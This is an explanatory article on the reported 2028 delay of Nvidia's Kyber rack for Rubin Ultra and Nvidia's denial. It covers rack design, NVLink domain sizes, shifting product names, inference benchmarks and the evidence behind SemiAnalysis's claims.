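# The reported delay of Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra, and Nvidia's denial

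## What are Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack?

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models, designed the Kyber server rack to hold 144 of its Rubin Ultra processors and planned to ship it in 2027. On 5 July 2026 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would not ship until 2028 because the circuit board at its centre was hard to manufacture. Nvidia replied the next day with one line, "Our roadmap is intact," which Tom's Hardware added to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

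Whether that sentence is true depends on what the roadmap was, which is hard to establish because Nvidia redesigned and renamed the rack between March 2025 and March 2026.

### From die to rack

A die is a single piece of silicon with a processor's circuits on it. Chip factories print each die through a mask, and the size of the mask limits the die to a little over 800 square millimetres. Nvidia's big dies are already close to that limit, so to get more computing power into one part, Nvidia mounts several dies side by side and adds stacks of fast memory next to them. The finished part is called a graphics processing unit (GPU) package.

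Each package of Rubin, the generation that began shipping in 2026, has two compute dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. Chief executive Jensen Huang gives the memory figure in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of his March keynote. Nvidia announced that Rubin Ultra, the larger successor, would have four dies and one terabyte of memory in 16 stacks, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026).

Packages go onto a tray, together with the ordinary processors (CPUs) that send them work and the network cards that link them to the rest of the data centre. The trays, which Nvidia and the trade press also call blades or sleds, slide into a rack.

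Inside the rack, the packages exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own link between GPUs. Nvidia connects every GPU to a set of switch chips, called NVSwitches, through which any GPU can reach any other at full speed. Wiring 72 GPUs directly to one another would take 2,556 connections (72 × 71 ÷ 2). The GPUs on one NVLink network form a scale-up domain. A model too big for one GPU runs much better inside a single domain than across several, so Nvidia puts the domain's size in its product names. An NVL72, for example, has an NVLink domain of 72 GPUs.

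Speed drops sharply at the edge of the domain. Nvidia rates the current NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, counting both directions, or 14.4 terabits per second each way. Between racks, the same GPU gets 1.6 terabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, or one ninth as much.

### Oberon, the current rack

Oberon is the rack Nvidia sells now. It arrived in 2024 with the Blackwell generation of GPUs, and Nvidia kept it for Rubin. The main Rubin product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is an Oberon rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs. In March, Nvidia (2026) promised it for the second half of the year, and shipments were starting in August (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*).

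Nvidia describes the layout in a technical post from the same March. Eighteen compute trays lie flat in the rack like drawers, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold the NVLink switches. The wiring between the trays runs down the back of the rack in a spine, or backplane. It consists of four cartridges containing 5,000 copper cables, with a total length of more than two miles. The full rack has 1.3 million components and weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes).

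Copper is cheap and reliable and wastes little energy, but at these speeds it only works over "a meter or two", as Huang put it in his March 2025 keynote. Glass fibre reaches much further, but it needs converters at each end to change between electrical signals and light. In Rev's transcript of the talk, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang holds up a plug-in converter that draws 30 watts and costs about $1,000. An engineer who wants more than 72 GPUs in one domain can therefore pay for optics or, as Nvidia did with Kyber, pack the GPUs closer together so that copper still reaches.

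### Kyber as Nvidia showed it in March 2026

Huang brought parts of a Kyber rack on stage at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, on 16 March 2026. The rack's compute sleds stand upright, side by side. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has described the display racks from both the 2025 and 2026 shows, counted two chassis with 18 sleds each and four GPU sockets per sled. That makes 144 GPU packages (2 × 18 × 4), twice as many as in Oberon. Each sled carries two Vera CPUs, for a total of 72.

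The rear edge of each sled plugs into the midplane (Nvidia also calls it the orthogonal backplane), a large circuit board that stands upright across the middle of the rack. The switch trays plug into the same board from behind. A signal from one GPU to another crosses the midplane to reach a switch, then crosses it again to reach the second GPU. Copper lines printed inside the board replace Oberon's bundles of cable. SemiAnalysis reported problems manufacturing this board.

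Observers at the show disagreed about how many switches Kyber needs. Lockwood guessed at six switch trays with six chips each, or 36 in total. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) counted twelve trays, and so 72 chips, in their review of the show for SemiAnalysis, *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*. The bandwidth figures support the higher count. If each of 144 GPUs sends 14.4 terabits per second, the switches have to take in about 2,074 terabits per second in total. One switch chip handles 28.8 terabits per second, so Kyber would need 72 of them.

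Patel and colleagues also found short copper cables inside the prototype switch trays. The cables ran from the chips to the midplane connectors, a distance too long for printed lines. Nvidia's term "cable-free" therefore describes the midplane more accurately than the whole rack.

The hardware Huang showed was still some way from a finished product. heise online noted that covers hid the places where the GPUs would go, and presumed that Nvidia had no finished samples. Shilov, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*, did not know whether the chip had "taped out", meaning that its finished design had been sent to the factory. Huang said in the keynote that it "is taping out". Patel and colleagues took their details from Kyber prototypes for ordinary Rubin and expected Nvidia to redo the design for Rubin Ultra, so the counts above may not match what customers get.

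Kyber uses liquid cooling by default, but the Vera Rubin version of Oberon is also fully liquid-cooled. Kyber differs more in its electrical supply. Current racks distribute power internally at 54 volts. The copper bar that carries it in Nvidia's newest Oberon-type rack can take up to 5,000 amperes, which at 54 volts is 270 kilowatts. In 2025 Nvidia put Kyber's consumption at 600 kilowatts, which would require more than 11,000 amperes at 54 volts but only 750 at 800 volts. Nvidia therefore planned Kyber around an 800-volt direct-current supply, with a separate cabinet of power equipment next to the rack. Lockwood saw one such cabinet at the 2026 show, made by the power-equipment company APC, with seven 110-kilowatt power units. With one held as a spare, the other six provide 660 kilowatts.

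### What Nvidia had promised

Nvidia announced the system at GTC in March 2025. Huang promised Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four dies per package, 600 kilowatts per rack and 2.5 million parts. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports that each package would reach 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) in FP4, a four-bit number format, and the rack would reach 15 exaflops (15,000 petaflops). Nvidia said the whole system would have 14 times the performance of its newest Blackwell rack at the time.

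Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) estimates that the Blackwell racks of the time drew about 120 kilowatts. Divided by the number of packages in each rack, that is about 1.7 kilowatts per package, compared with about 4.2 for Kyber at 600 kilowatts.

Huang also said he was announcing the product more than two years early because customers have to arrange land, power and money for a data centre two or three years ahead, and he did not want to surprise them. A delay to Kyber therefore matters to customers, because a company that relied on the 2025 roadmap could by 2026 be building halls for 600-kilowatt racks.

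Some companies were at least preparing the electrical side. In October 2025, Nvidia named CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Oracle and Together AI among the cloud companies designing for 800 volts. It did so at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group founded by Meta that shares data-centre designs. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, was building a 40-megawatt data centre for 800 volts, and the server maker HPE announced that its products would support Kyber. In its post on the event, Nvidia called Kyber the successor to Oberon and repeated its promise that the rack would hold 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs "by 2027".

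When Huang showed Kyber again in March 2026, it had 36 thick sleds in place of the 2025 mock-up's 72 thin blades, which were split among four chassis. Lockwood wrote that the rack appeared to have lost half its GPU density and wondered whether it now drew 300 kilowatts, since Nvidia had not restated the power figure. But by Patel and colleagues' count, both versions hold 144 GPU packages, with two on each old blade and four on each new sled. That count is consistent with the performance Nvidia announced in 2025, because 144 packages at 100 petaflops each make 14.4 exaflops, or the advertised 15 when rounded up. A placard at the 2025 show advertised "up to 16 GPUs" per blade, which would make 1,152 in the rack, but Lockwood could not reconcile it with the rest, and it fits none of Nvidia's other numbers. The new rack's power draw remains uncertain, but the lower blade count is no reason to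 assume it has halved.

The bandwidth between the GPUs does seem to have been reduced. In 2025 Nvidia advertised 1.5 petabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for the rack, and Lockwood's notes on that year's slides list 144 switches. A year later Patel and colleagues counted 72 switch chips, and Shilov expected the new switch generation to keep the existing speed of 3.6 terabytes per second. If that is the speed per GPU, 144 GPUs would have a total of about 0.52 petabytes per second, roughly a third of what Nvidia advertised in 2025.

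Nvidia's 2026 material is vaguer about Kyber's date than its 2025 material was. Its technical post from March 2026 lists Rubin Ultra in domains of 72, 144 and 576 GPUs, with Kyber as the 144-GPU version, but gives no date for Kyber. Reporters at the show still wrote that it would come in 2027, with heise online specifying the second half of the year and Shilov writing "sometime in 2027". Huang also told customers who preferred to change nothing that they could stay with Oberon, so the roadmap already included a version of Rubin Ultra that did not need the new rack.

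The chip's design was also in doubt. On 30 June 2026, five days before the SemiAnalysis report on Kyber, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a claim that Nvidia had cut the package from four dies to two.

### Why NVL576 has two meanings

Nvidia counted each Blackwell package as one GPU, even though it has two dies, so a rack with 72 packages was called the NVL72. In the March 2025 keynote, Huang called this a mistake and said Nvidia would make a one-time change and count every die as a GPU from then on. The first Rubin rack, with 72 packages of two dies each, therefore became the NVL144, and Kyber, with 144 packages of four dies each, became the NVL576.

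Nvidia then went back to counting packages. SiliconANGLE (2025) still used the name "Vera Rubin NVL144" in mid-October 2025. Nvidia later edited its own Open Compute Project post to call the same rack the Vera Rubin NVL72, and added a note about a "branding change". It did not change the description of Kyber, so the post now uses a package count for one rack and a die count for the other.

By March 2026 Nvidia was calling the Kyber rack NVL144, a name it had used for the Oberon rack five months earlier. It gave the name NVL576 to a new system of eight Oberon racks, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between them. With 72 packages per rack and four dies per package, the system has 576 packages and 2,304 dies, four times as many dies as the 2025 system with the same name. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing. For Feynman, the generation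 after Rubin Ultra, Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks the same way in a system called NVL1152 (8 × 144).

The trade press has also confused the names. In July, Tom's Hardware wrote that Kyber's midplane connects eight Oberon racks, mixing up Kyber with the new NVL576. The midplane connects only components inside a single Kyber rack.

The table uses Nvidia's 2026 names and assumes the four-die Rubin Ultra that Nvidia announced. If each package had two dies instead, the die counts in the three Rubin Ultra rows would halve.

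| System | Racks | GPU packages | Compute dies | Links between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 1 Oberon | 72 | 144 | Copper cables | Shipping since 2024 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 ("NVL144" in 2025) | 1 Oberon | 72 | 144 | Copper cables | Shipping since summer 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 1 Oberon | 72 | 288 | Copper cables | Planned for 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra Kyber NVL144 ("NVL576" in 2025) | 1 Kyber | 144 | 576 | Copper midplane | Promised for the second half of 2027; delay to 2028 reported |
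| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2026 meaning) | 8 Oberon | 576 | 2,304 | Copper within racks, optics between them | Planned |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 8 Kyber | 1,152 | Not announced | Optics between racks | Planned; Feynman is due in 2028 |

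## Why does it matter how many GPUs one rack connects?

Most large AI models run on many GPUs that exchange data at every step. A larger scale-up domain keeps more of that exchange on NVLink. In tests, going from 8 GPUs per domain to 72 has sometimes made no difference to each GPU's output and sometimes raised it as much as fourfold, depending on the model and how fast each user gets an answer. Nobody can yet measure the effect of Kyber's increase from 72 to 144 because Nvidia has not shipped the rack.

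### Scale-up and scale-out

Engineers call the fast network inside a domain "scale-up" and the network that joins domains "scale-out". A scale-out network can connect many thousands of GPUs, but their data passes through several switches that also carry other traffic. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria for a scale-up domain rather than a fixed size: whether it has enough processors for the job, gives each one enough bandwidth (typically hundreds of gigabytes per second), and completes an exchange within microseconds (millionths of a second).

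In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second and the newest network card carries 100, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*. Some Blackwell servers have an older card that is half as fast. For Rubin, Nvidia doubled both the NVLink speed and the number of network cards per GPU, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) in *Vera Rubin*.

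| GPU and network card | Inside the domain, each way | Between domains, each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, older card | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 |
| Blackwell, newer card | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 |
| Rubin, two cards | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 9 |

### Splitting one layer: tensor parallelism

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of learned numbers, called weights. In tensor parallelism, engineers split these tables among several GPUs. Each GPU computes only part of the result, so the GPUs must combine their parts before the next step can start.

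Xu and colleagues calculate how quickly GPUs must communicate to run Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. They assume the GPUs combine results twice per layer, or 252 times per token. If the model has to produce a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and can spend a tenth of that time on communication, each exchange has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. The data for one token is only 33 kilobytes, which even a 100 GB/s link carries in a third of a microsecond. The fixed delays of starting, switching and synchronising take up most of the time in each exchange.

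Bandwidth matters more when the model reads a long prompt, because it processes thousands of tokens at once. With 8,192 tokens and eight GPUs, each GPU has to send about 470 megabytes per exchange. To send that in one to two milliseconds, it needs 235 to 470 GB/s, which is more than Rubin's scale-out network provides.

Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, benefits from fast links but does not require 144 GPUs. Meta ran Llama 3.1 on two servers with eight GPUs each. Each server held half the layers and split each layer across its eight GPUs, so data only had to cross the slower network between the servers at the model's halfway point.

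### Spreading out the experts: expert parallelism

Larger domains matter more for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many blocks of weights called experts. A small routing step selects a few experts for each token. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, has 256 experts per layer and selects eight of them for each token, in addition to one that handles every token.

Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. At every mixture-of-experts layer, the GPU that holds a token sends copies of it to the GPUs with the selected experts. Those GPUs send back their results, which the first GPU adds up. Engineers call the two transfers dispatch and combine. DeepSeek R1 has about 60 such layers, so it makes roughly 120 transfers each time it runs, and any GPU may have to send data to any other.

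Spreading a model's experts over more GPUs reduces how much each GPU reads from memory. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* gives figures for a model with 384 experts per layer. Each GPU has to read the weights of 96 experts per layer at every step when the model is spread over four GPUs, but only 24 when it is spread over 16. Each expert also receives tokens from more GPUs, so a single read of its weights serves more users. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all spread experts widely in production.

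### A worked example

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives a simple estimate of the transfer time. It treats a token as a list of about 7,000 numbers. Dispatch uses one byte per number, combine uses two, and each token goes to nine experts, for a total of 189,000 bytes per token per layer (3 × 7,000 × 9). If each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, it sends 6.05 megabytes per layer, which takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s and 6.7 at 900 GB/s. Over the model's 61 layers, the paper puts the theoretical speed limit at 67 tokens per second per user on the slower link and about 1,200 on the faster one.

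The same method works for Rubin's link speeds. Suppose tokens select experts evenly, every copy travels separately, the links run at their full rated speed, and there are no fixed delays. If engineers spread the experts over two Oberon racks, half the copies must cross between racks at 200 GB/s.

| Arrangement | Data sent between racks, per GPU and layer | Time per layer | Time for 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
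| 72 GPUs in one Oberon rack | None | 3.4 µs | 0.20 ms |
| 144 GPUs in two Oberon racks | 3.02 MB | 15.1 µs | 0.92 ms |
| 144 GPUs in one Kyber rack | None | 3.4 µs | 0.20 ms |

Kyber's transfers take as long as Oberon's, because each GPU sends the same amount of data over links of the same speed, but Kyber spends less time reading memory. A Rubin GPU can read 22 terabytes per second, so Oberon's 72 GPUs need 0.21 milliseconds to read all of DeepSeek R1's weights once, at half a byte per weight. Kyber's 144 GPUs need 0.11 milliseconds, which would save about 0.1 milliseconds per step. Spreading the model over two Oberon racks would save the same time but add 0.7 milliseconds of transfers, so an operator would do better to run a separate copy of the model in each rack.

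Bigger models gain more from a larger domain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a four-bit format by the method in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Doubling the domain from 72 to 144 GPUs would save nearly 0.5 milliseconds per step. That is about 5% of the step time at 100 steps per second, when each step lasts 10 milliseconds, and almost a quarter at 500 steps per second. If Rubin Ultra keeps its 16 memory stacks, its memory should be faster than Rubin's, and the saving would be smaller.

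The estimate exaggerates the penalty for crossing between racks because it leaves out fixed delays. Li and colleagues timed dispatch and combine on eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs with one token on each, so there was almost no data to move. The two transfers still took 17.4 microseconds with their own software and 47.9 with DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library. Adding 17 microseconds to the estimates for both 144-GPU arrangements gives about 20 microseconds for Kyber and 32 for two Oberon racks, a ratio of 1.6 instead of the table's 4.5. The delay between racks is probably longer than 17 microseconds, so the true ratio should be somewhat higher.

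Software can also reduce the traffic between racks. A GPU could send one copy of each token to the other rack, where another GPU would forward it to the right experts. If that rack also added up its results before returning them, the data crossing between racks would fall from 3.02 megabytes to 0.67, and the crossing time from 15.1 microseconds to 3.4. Li and colleagues report that DeepEP forwards tokens between the two kinds of network for training and for reading prompts. For generating text, it has sent tokens directly to their destinations, presumably because an extra stop adds delay.

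A larger domain does not help a model that fits on one GPU, and it does little for attention, the part of each layer where the model looks back over the conversation. To generate each new token, a GPU has to read the stored record of that user's conversation, and it cannot reuse that read for other users as it can when it reads an expert's weights. Zhao and colleagues note that attention typically takes up most of the time in real use, where conversations are long.

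### Measured gains from 8 GPUs to 72

SemiAnalysis ran the most direct comparison, *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, in May 2026. It tested the same model with the same Nvidia software on an Oberon rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs in one domain and on Blackwell servers with eight GPUs per domain, joined by the older 50 GB/s network. Prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens each. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so SemiAnalysis compared the systems at equal speeds per user.

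| Tokens per second for each user | 72-GPU domain: tokens per second per GPU | 8-GPU domains: tokens per second per GPU | Output ratio | Cost advantage of the 72-GPU domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
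| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The cost column accounts for the rack's higher price, which SemiAnalysis puts at $2.21 per GPU-hour, compared with $1.95 for the servers. At 125 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.15 on the rack and $0.58 on the servers.

The rack did best where it spread the experts over 32 GPUs. Above 200 tokens per second, both systems used groups of eight, and the rack's extra links made little difference. The peak of 4.39 is less certain than the other values because the rack has no listed runs between 91 and 164 tokens per second, and the value at 125 appears to be interpolated. Servers with the newer network cards would probably have narrowed the gap. Since no run used an expert group larger than 32 GPUs, the test provides little evidence about whether connecting 144 GPUs would beat connecting 72.

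In the Kimi K2.5 test, the rack's peak output per GPU was 3.13 times that of the servers, but the comparison was less even because only the rack used separate GPUs to process prompts and generate answers. Within the rack, output per GPU was the same (about 12,580 tokens per second) whether SemiAnalysis used 8 or 16 GPUs to generate answers, but users received tokens about 1.6 times as fast with 16.

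In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, which tests another model on long sessions of AI agents, eight-GPU servers produced more output per dollar than the racks. SemiAnalysis blamed a bottleneck in the software that assigns requests to GPUs and a lack of well-tuned code for spreading this model across many GPUs. It expected Nvidia to improve the racks' results.

### Diminishing returns within a rack

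Li and colleagues varied the group size inside a single Oberon rack. They timed one layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 384 experts per layer, and kept the number of tokens per GPU constant as they added GPUs. The times are in microseconds.

| Tokens per GPU | Software | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 32 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| 16 | Nvidia | 66.4 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
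| 128 | Nvidia | 181.7 | 124.7 | 120.9 | 102.6 |
| 128 | DeepSeek (MegaMoE) | 179.3 | 121.0 | 91.2 | 86.6 |

With one token per GPU, each GPU uses about six experts whatever the group's size, so spreading the experts over more GPUs doesn't reduce how much each one reads. With 128 tokens per GPU, going from 8 to 64 GPUs cuts the time by almost half, but most of the gain comes early. The last doubling, from 32 to 64, saves 15% with Nvidia's software and 5% with DeepSeek's. If the trend continued, going from 72 to 144 would speed this model up very little. Kimi K3 has more to gain from larger groups, since it has 896 experts per layer and a group of 64 GPUs still has 14 on each. But it also sends each token to as many as 16 experts, and its transfers slow down more as the group grows.

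Long prompts make a better case for large domains, though so far only in simulation. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) modelled 64 prompts of 128,000 tokens each on a variant of DeepSeek R1. On 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, computation took 56 seconds and communication took 20, with some overlap. On 288 GPUs in four racks, computation fell to 14 seconds but communication rose to 36. Putting all 288 in one optical domain cut communication to 2.3 seconds and made the whole job almost three times as fast. But the modelled optical links also had four times the bandwidth of NVLink, so the result does not isolate the effect of domain size. Within a single rack, the extra bandwidth alone made the job only 1.25 times as fast.

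Results for training are mixed as well. For a model with 480 billion weights, *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) reports that domain size made little difference with 8,000 GPUs. With 32,000, utilisation per GPU was 87% in domains of 32 and 68% in domains of eight. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which describes a smaller open model, reports no significant gain from expert parallelism, because the long training texts already gave each expert enough work to keep a GPU busy.

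### How software hides slower links

A GPU can calculate and communicate at the same time. Zhao and colleagues split each batch of tokens in two, so that one half is in transit while the GPU works on the other. If the calculation takes longer than the transfer, the transfer adds almost no time. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found that this works over NVLink for medium-sized batches in groups of 8 to 16 GPUs. Over a 50 GB/s network, the same transfer takes 18 times as long, which is longer than the calculation.

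The size of the pieces matters too. Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that small pieces leave the GPU's arithmetic units partly idle, while large ones keep the GPU waiting for the first piece to arrive. The best size ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, depending on the model. They rewrote the software using this and other findings, and trained a model 1.41 times as fast on the same hardware, 512 GPUs in Oberon racks. For running models, LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports a gain of up to eight times in under four months on the same type of rack. Tests of early software can therefore badly understate what a given domain size can do.

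Newer chips also bring large gains without a larger domain. Ibarra and colleagues analysed tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production Vera Rubin NVL72. Running DeepSeek R1, the rack produced about twice the output per megawatt of the Blackwell Ultra rack at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times the output near 200. Both racks have 72 GPUs. Customers who received Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks would miss the benefits of a 144-GPU domain but would still get the newer chip.

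## What did SemiAnalysis report in July 2026?

SemiAnalysis published its report in six posts on X on Sunday 5 July, when it was already Monday morning in Asia. The first post began "MASSIVE DELAY". The fullest press account is *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. SemiAnalysis presented some claims as fact and others as forecasts or opinions, and it had published several of the claims before.

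| Claim in the thread | How SemiAnalysis put it | What it had published earlier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber NVL144 is more than 12 months late and will come in 2028 | As fact | March: part of the Rubin Ultra range, with no delay. June: suppliers for Kyber will face pressure on their schedules |
| The cause is a midplane that is hard to manufacture | As fact | March: a description of the board |
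| Nvidia has cancelled NVL72x2, a substitute for Kyber | As fact | Not among the systems it listed in March |
| NVL576 will be late or limited to small volumes | As likely | March: small volumes, for testing |
| Nvidia has cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra | As fact | 30 June: the same claim |
| Nvidia will sell many more Oberon racks to make up the gap | As a forecast, without hedging | 30 June: a forecast that Nvidia's revenue would beat expectations |
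| Nvidia has "no proven solution" for a larger Rubin Ultra domain | As its own judgement | March: a list of domains with up to 576 GPUs |

The press accounts quote no document, test result, production figure or named supplier from the thread, so readers had to take SemiAnalysis's claims on trust.

### The delay and its cause

SemiAnalysis said Kyber would arrive in 2028 but, as far as the coverage shows, did not give a month. Nvidia had promised the rack for the second half of 2027, so a delay of more than 12 months that ends in 2028 points to the second half of that year. It is also unclear whether 2028 refers to the first racks or to large volumes, which can be many months apart. Tom's Hardware took it to mean when Nvidia would start shipping.

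Although SemiAnalysis stated the new date as fact, any date in 2028 was a forecast in July 2026. The firm could have learned that Nvidia or a supplier had changed its schedule, but nobody could know whether the new schedule would hold.

SemiAnalysis attributed the delay to the midplane, which it wrote "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint", as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. That could mean that too many boards are defective, that too few factories can make them, or that they cost too much. News reports were more definite. The Next Web wrote that Nvidia could not yet build the board at scale, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* describes the board as extremely difficult to produce without defects. Several articles also gave specifications, such as a stack of 78 layers, but Tom's Hardware credits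 those to other trade analyses.

### The alternatives to Kyber

Nvidia had been working on a fallback, NVL72x2, which would have joined two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". This may be the easiest claim in the thread to check, because if several large customers rejected the design, people there must have seen it.

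A cancelled design can still return, however. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) reports that Nvidia at first dropped NVL36x2, a paired rack in the Blackwell generation, but that its partners built it anyway.

SemiAnalysis was less definite about NVL576, the system of eight Oberon racks. It wrote that NVL576 would "likely" arrive late or in small volumes because of problems with co-packaged optics (CPO), optical links built into the same package as a switch chip. It also did not expect NVSwitches with CPO to be ready until the Feynman generation.

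If Kyber is late, NVL72x2 is cancelled and NVL576 is scarce, customers have no established way to buy a Rubin Ultra domain of more than 72 GPUs in 2027. SemiAnalysis described this as "no proven solution" and saw an opening for AMD and Google. Tom's Hardware went a little further than SemiAnalysis, which had allowed for a few NVL576 systems, and concluded that the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 might only match Oberon's. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia also had a prototype Blackwell version of NVL576 running on plug-in optics, though they had judged an earlier design of that kind far too expensive to sell. "No proven solution" therefore refers to products that customers can order in quantity rather than to prototypes.

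### The smaller Rubin Ultra

On 30 June, SemiAnalysis had already reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die chip, which it blamed on "manufacturing execution concerns". Shilov noted at the time that the remaining version has two dies and eight stacks of memory instead of 16. SemiAnalysis put its real performance at about half that of the four-die version.

This was not entirely new even on 30 June. 龙's *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* quotes X users who complained that another account had posted the same information in March. It also gives a more specific cause, from the research outlet Global Semi Research. With four large dies in a two-by-two arrangement, the base of the package warped in several directions, so the dies did not touch it fully and some of their electrical connections failed. Nvidia's chip manufacturer, TSMC, was developing a packaging method based on large rectangular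 panels, but planned to start mass production between late 2028 and mid-2029, too late for a 2027 product.

Commentators disagreed about how much performance customers would lose. One critic on X wrote that the number of dies had not changed. Wccftech likewise expected Nvidia to keep the performance it had announced, by putting four two-die packages on each Kyber server. That keeps eight dies on each server, as in the 2025 mock-up, but the rack now holds half as many servers, so it would have 288 dies (36 × 4 × 2) instead of the 576 Nvidia advertised in 2025. Nvidia would need eight packages on each server to reach 576.

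By this count, even if the Kyber rack arrived on time, it would have about half the computing power customers were promised, unless Nvidia made each die faster. The rack would still have a 144-GPU domain, because Nvidia now counts each package as one GPU, but each GPU would be smaller.

### What SemiAnalysis did not claim

SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. It did not report that Nvidia had cancelled Kyber, that the Rubin Ultra chip itself would be late, or that any GPUs were defective. The warping affected a package design that Nvidia then dropped, and the midplane is part of the rack, not the GPU.

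Tom's Hardware pointed out that the reported delay did not include the 2026 Rubin systems either. SemiAnalysis was optimistic about those systems. On 30 June, the same day as its post about the four-die chip, it forecast that Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing would be about 20% above Wall Street's expectations for the second half of the company's 2027 financial year, which runs to January 2027. *SemiAnalysis：英伟达Rubin平台的冰与火*, another Wallstreetcn article, by 李, says SemiAnalysis expected this because suppliers had solved a problem with Rubin's memory and Nvidia had stocked up on silicon wafers.

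That forecast helps explain the claim that Nvidia would make up the gap with more Oberon racks. In the posts 龙 quotes, this is SemiAnalysis's prediction, though The Decoder wrote that Nvidia "plans" to do it.

### Errors in the early coverage

Tom's Hardware wrote incorrectly that the midplane connects eight Oberon racks, probably because SemiAnalysis's thread described the midplane problem and NVL576 in consecutive sentences. Quartz (2026) also wrote incorrectly that NVL576 would connect eight Kyber racks, which describes the later NVL1152.

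Patel and colleagues counted two midplanes in each Kyber rack in March, one for each chassis, so one board does not serve eight racks. Lockwood had described a passive midplane in each chassis of the 2025 prototype.

The mix-up matters for judging the report because it wrongly suggests that one faulty part, a midplane connecting eight racks, could explain both delays. SemiAnalysis reported two unrelated problems with the same year's products, one with the circuit boards in Kyber NVL144 and the other with the optics in NVL576. Solving one would not solve the other. For example, better optics would not help Kyber NVL144, because all the links between its GPUs are copper.

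CNBC covered the six-post thread on 6 July, and ServerNews, Quartz and The Next Web all drew on CNBC's story. Because all four accounts rely on the same thread, the number of articles adds little to the evidence for a delay.

### What had changed since March

In their 24 March review of GTC, Patel and colleagues listed four sizes of Rubin Ultra system, with 72, 144, 288 and 576 GPUs. The third, NVL288, would have joined two Kyber racks with copper cables. Nvidia had not discussed it publicly, but Patel and colleagues reported that companies in the supply chain had explored it. In March the group considered it possible that copper alone would connect 288 Rubin Ultra GPUs, but by July SemiAnalysis saw no proven way to connect more than 72.

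The free part of the March article contains no warning that Kyber would be late. Patel and colleagues cautioned that the roadmap was "highly likely to shift", but they were writing about NVL1152, which was still years away. They had less to revise on NVL576 because they had expected it only in test volumes. In the July thread, SemiAnalysis added that even the test systems might be late.

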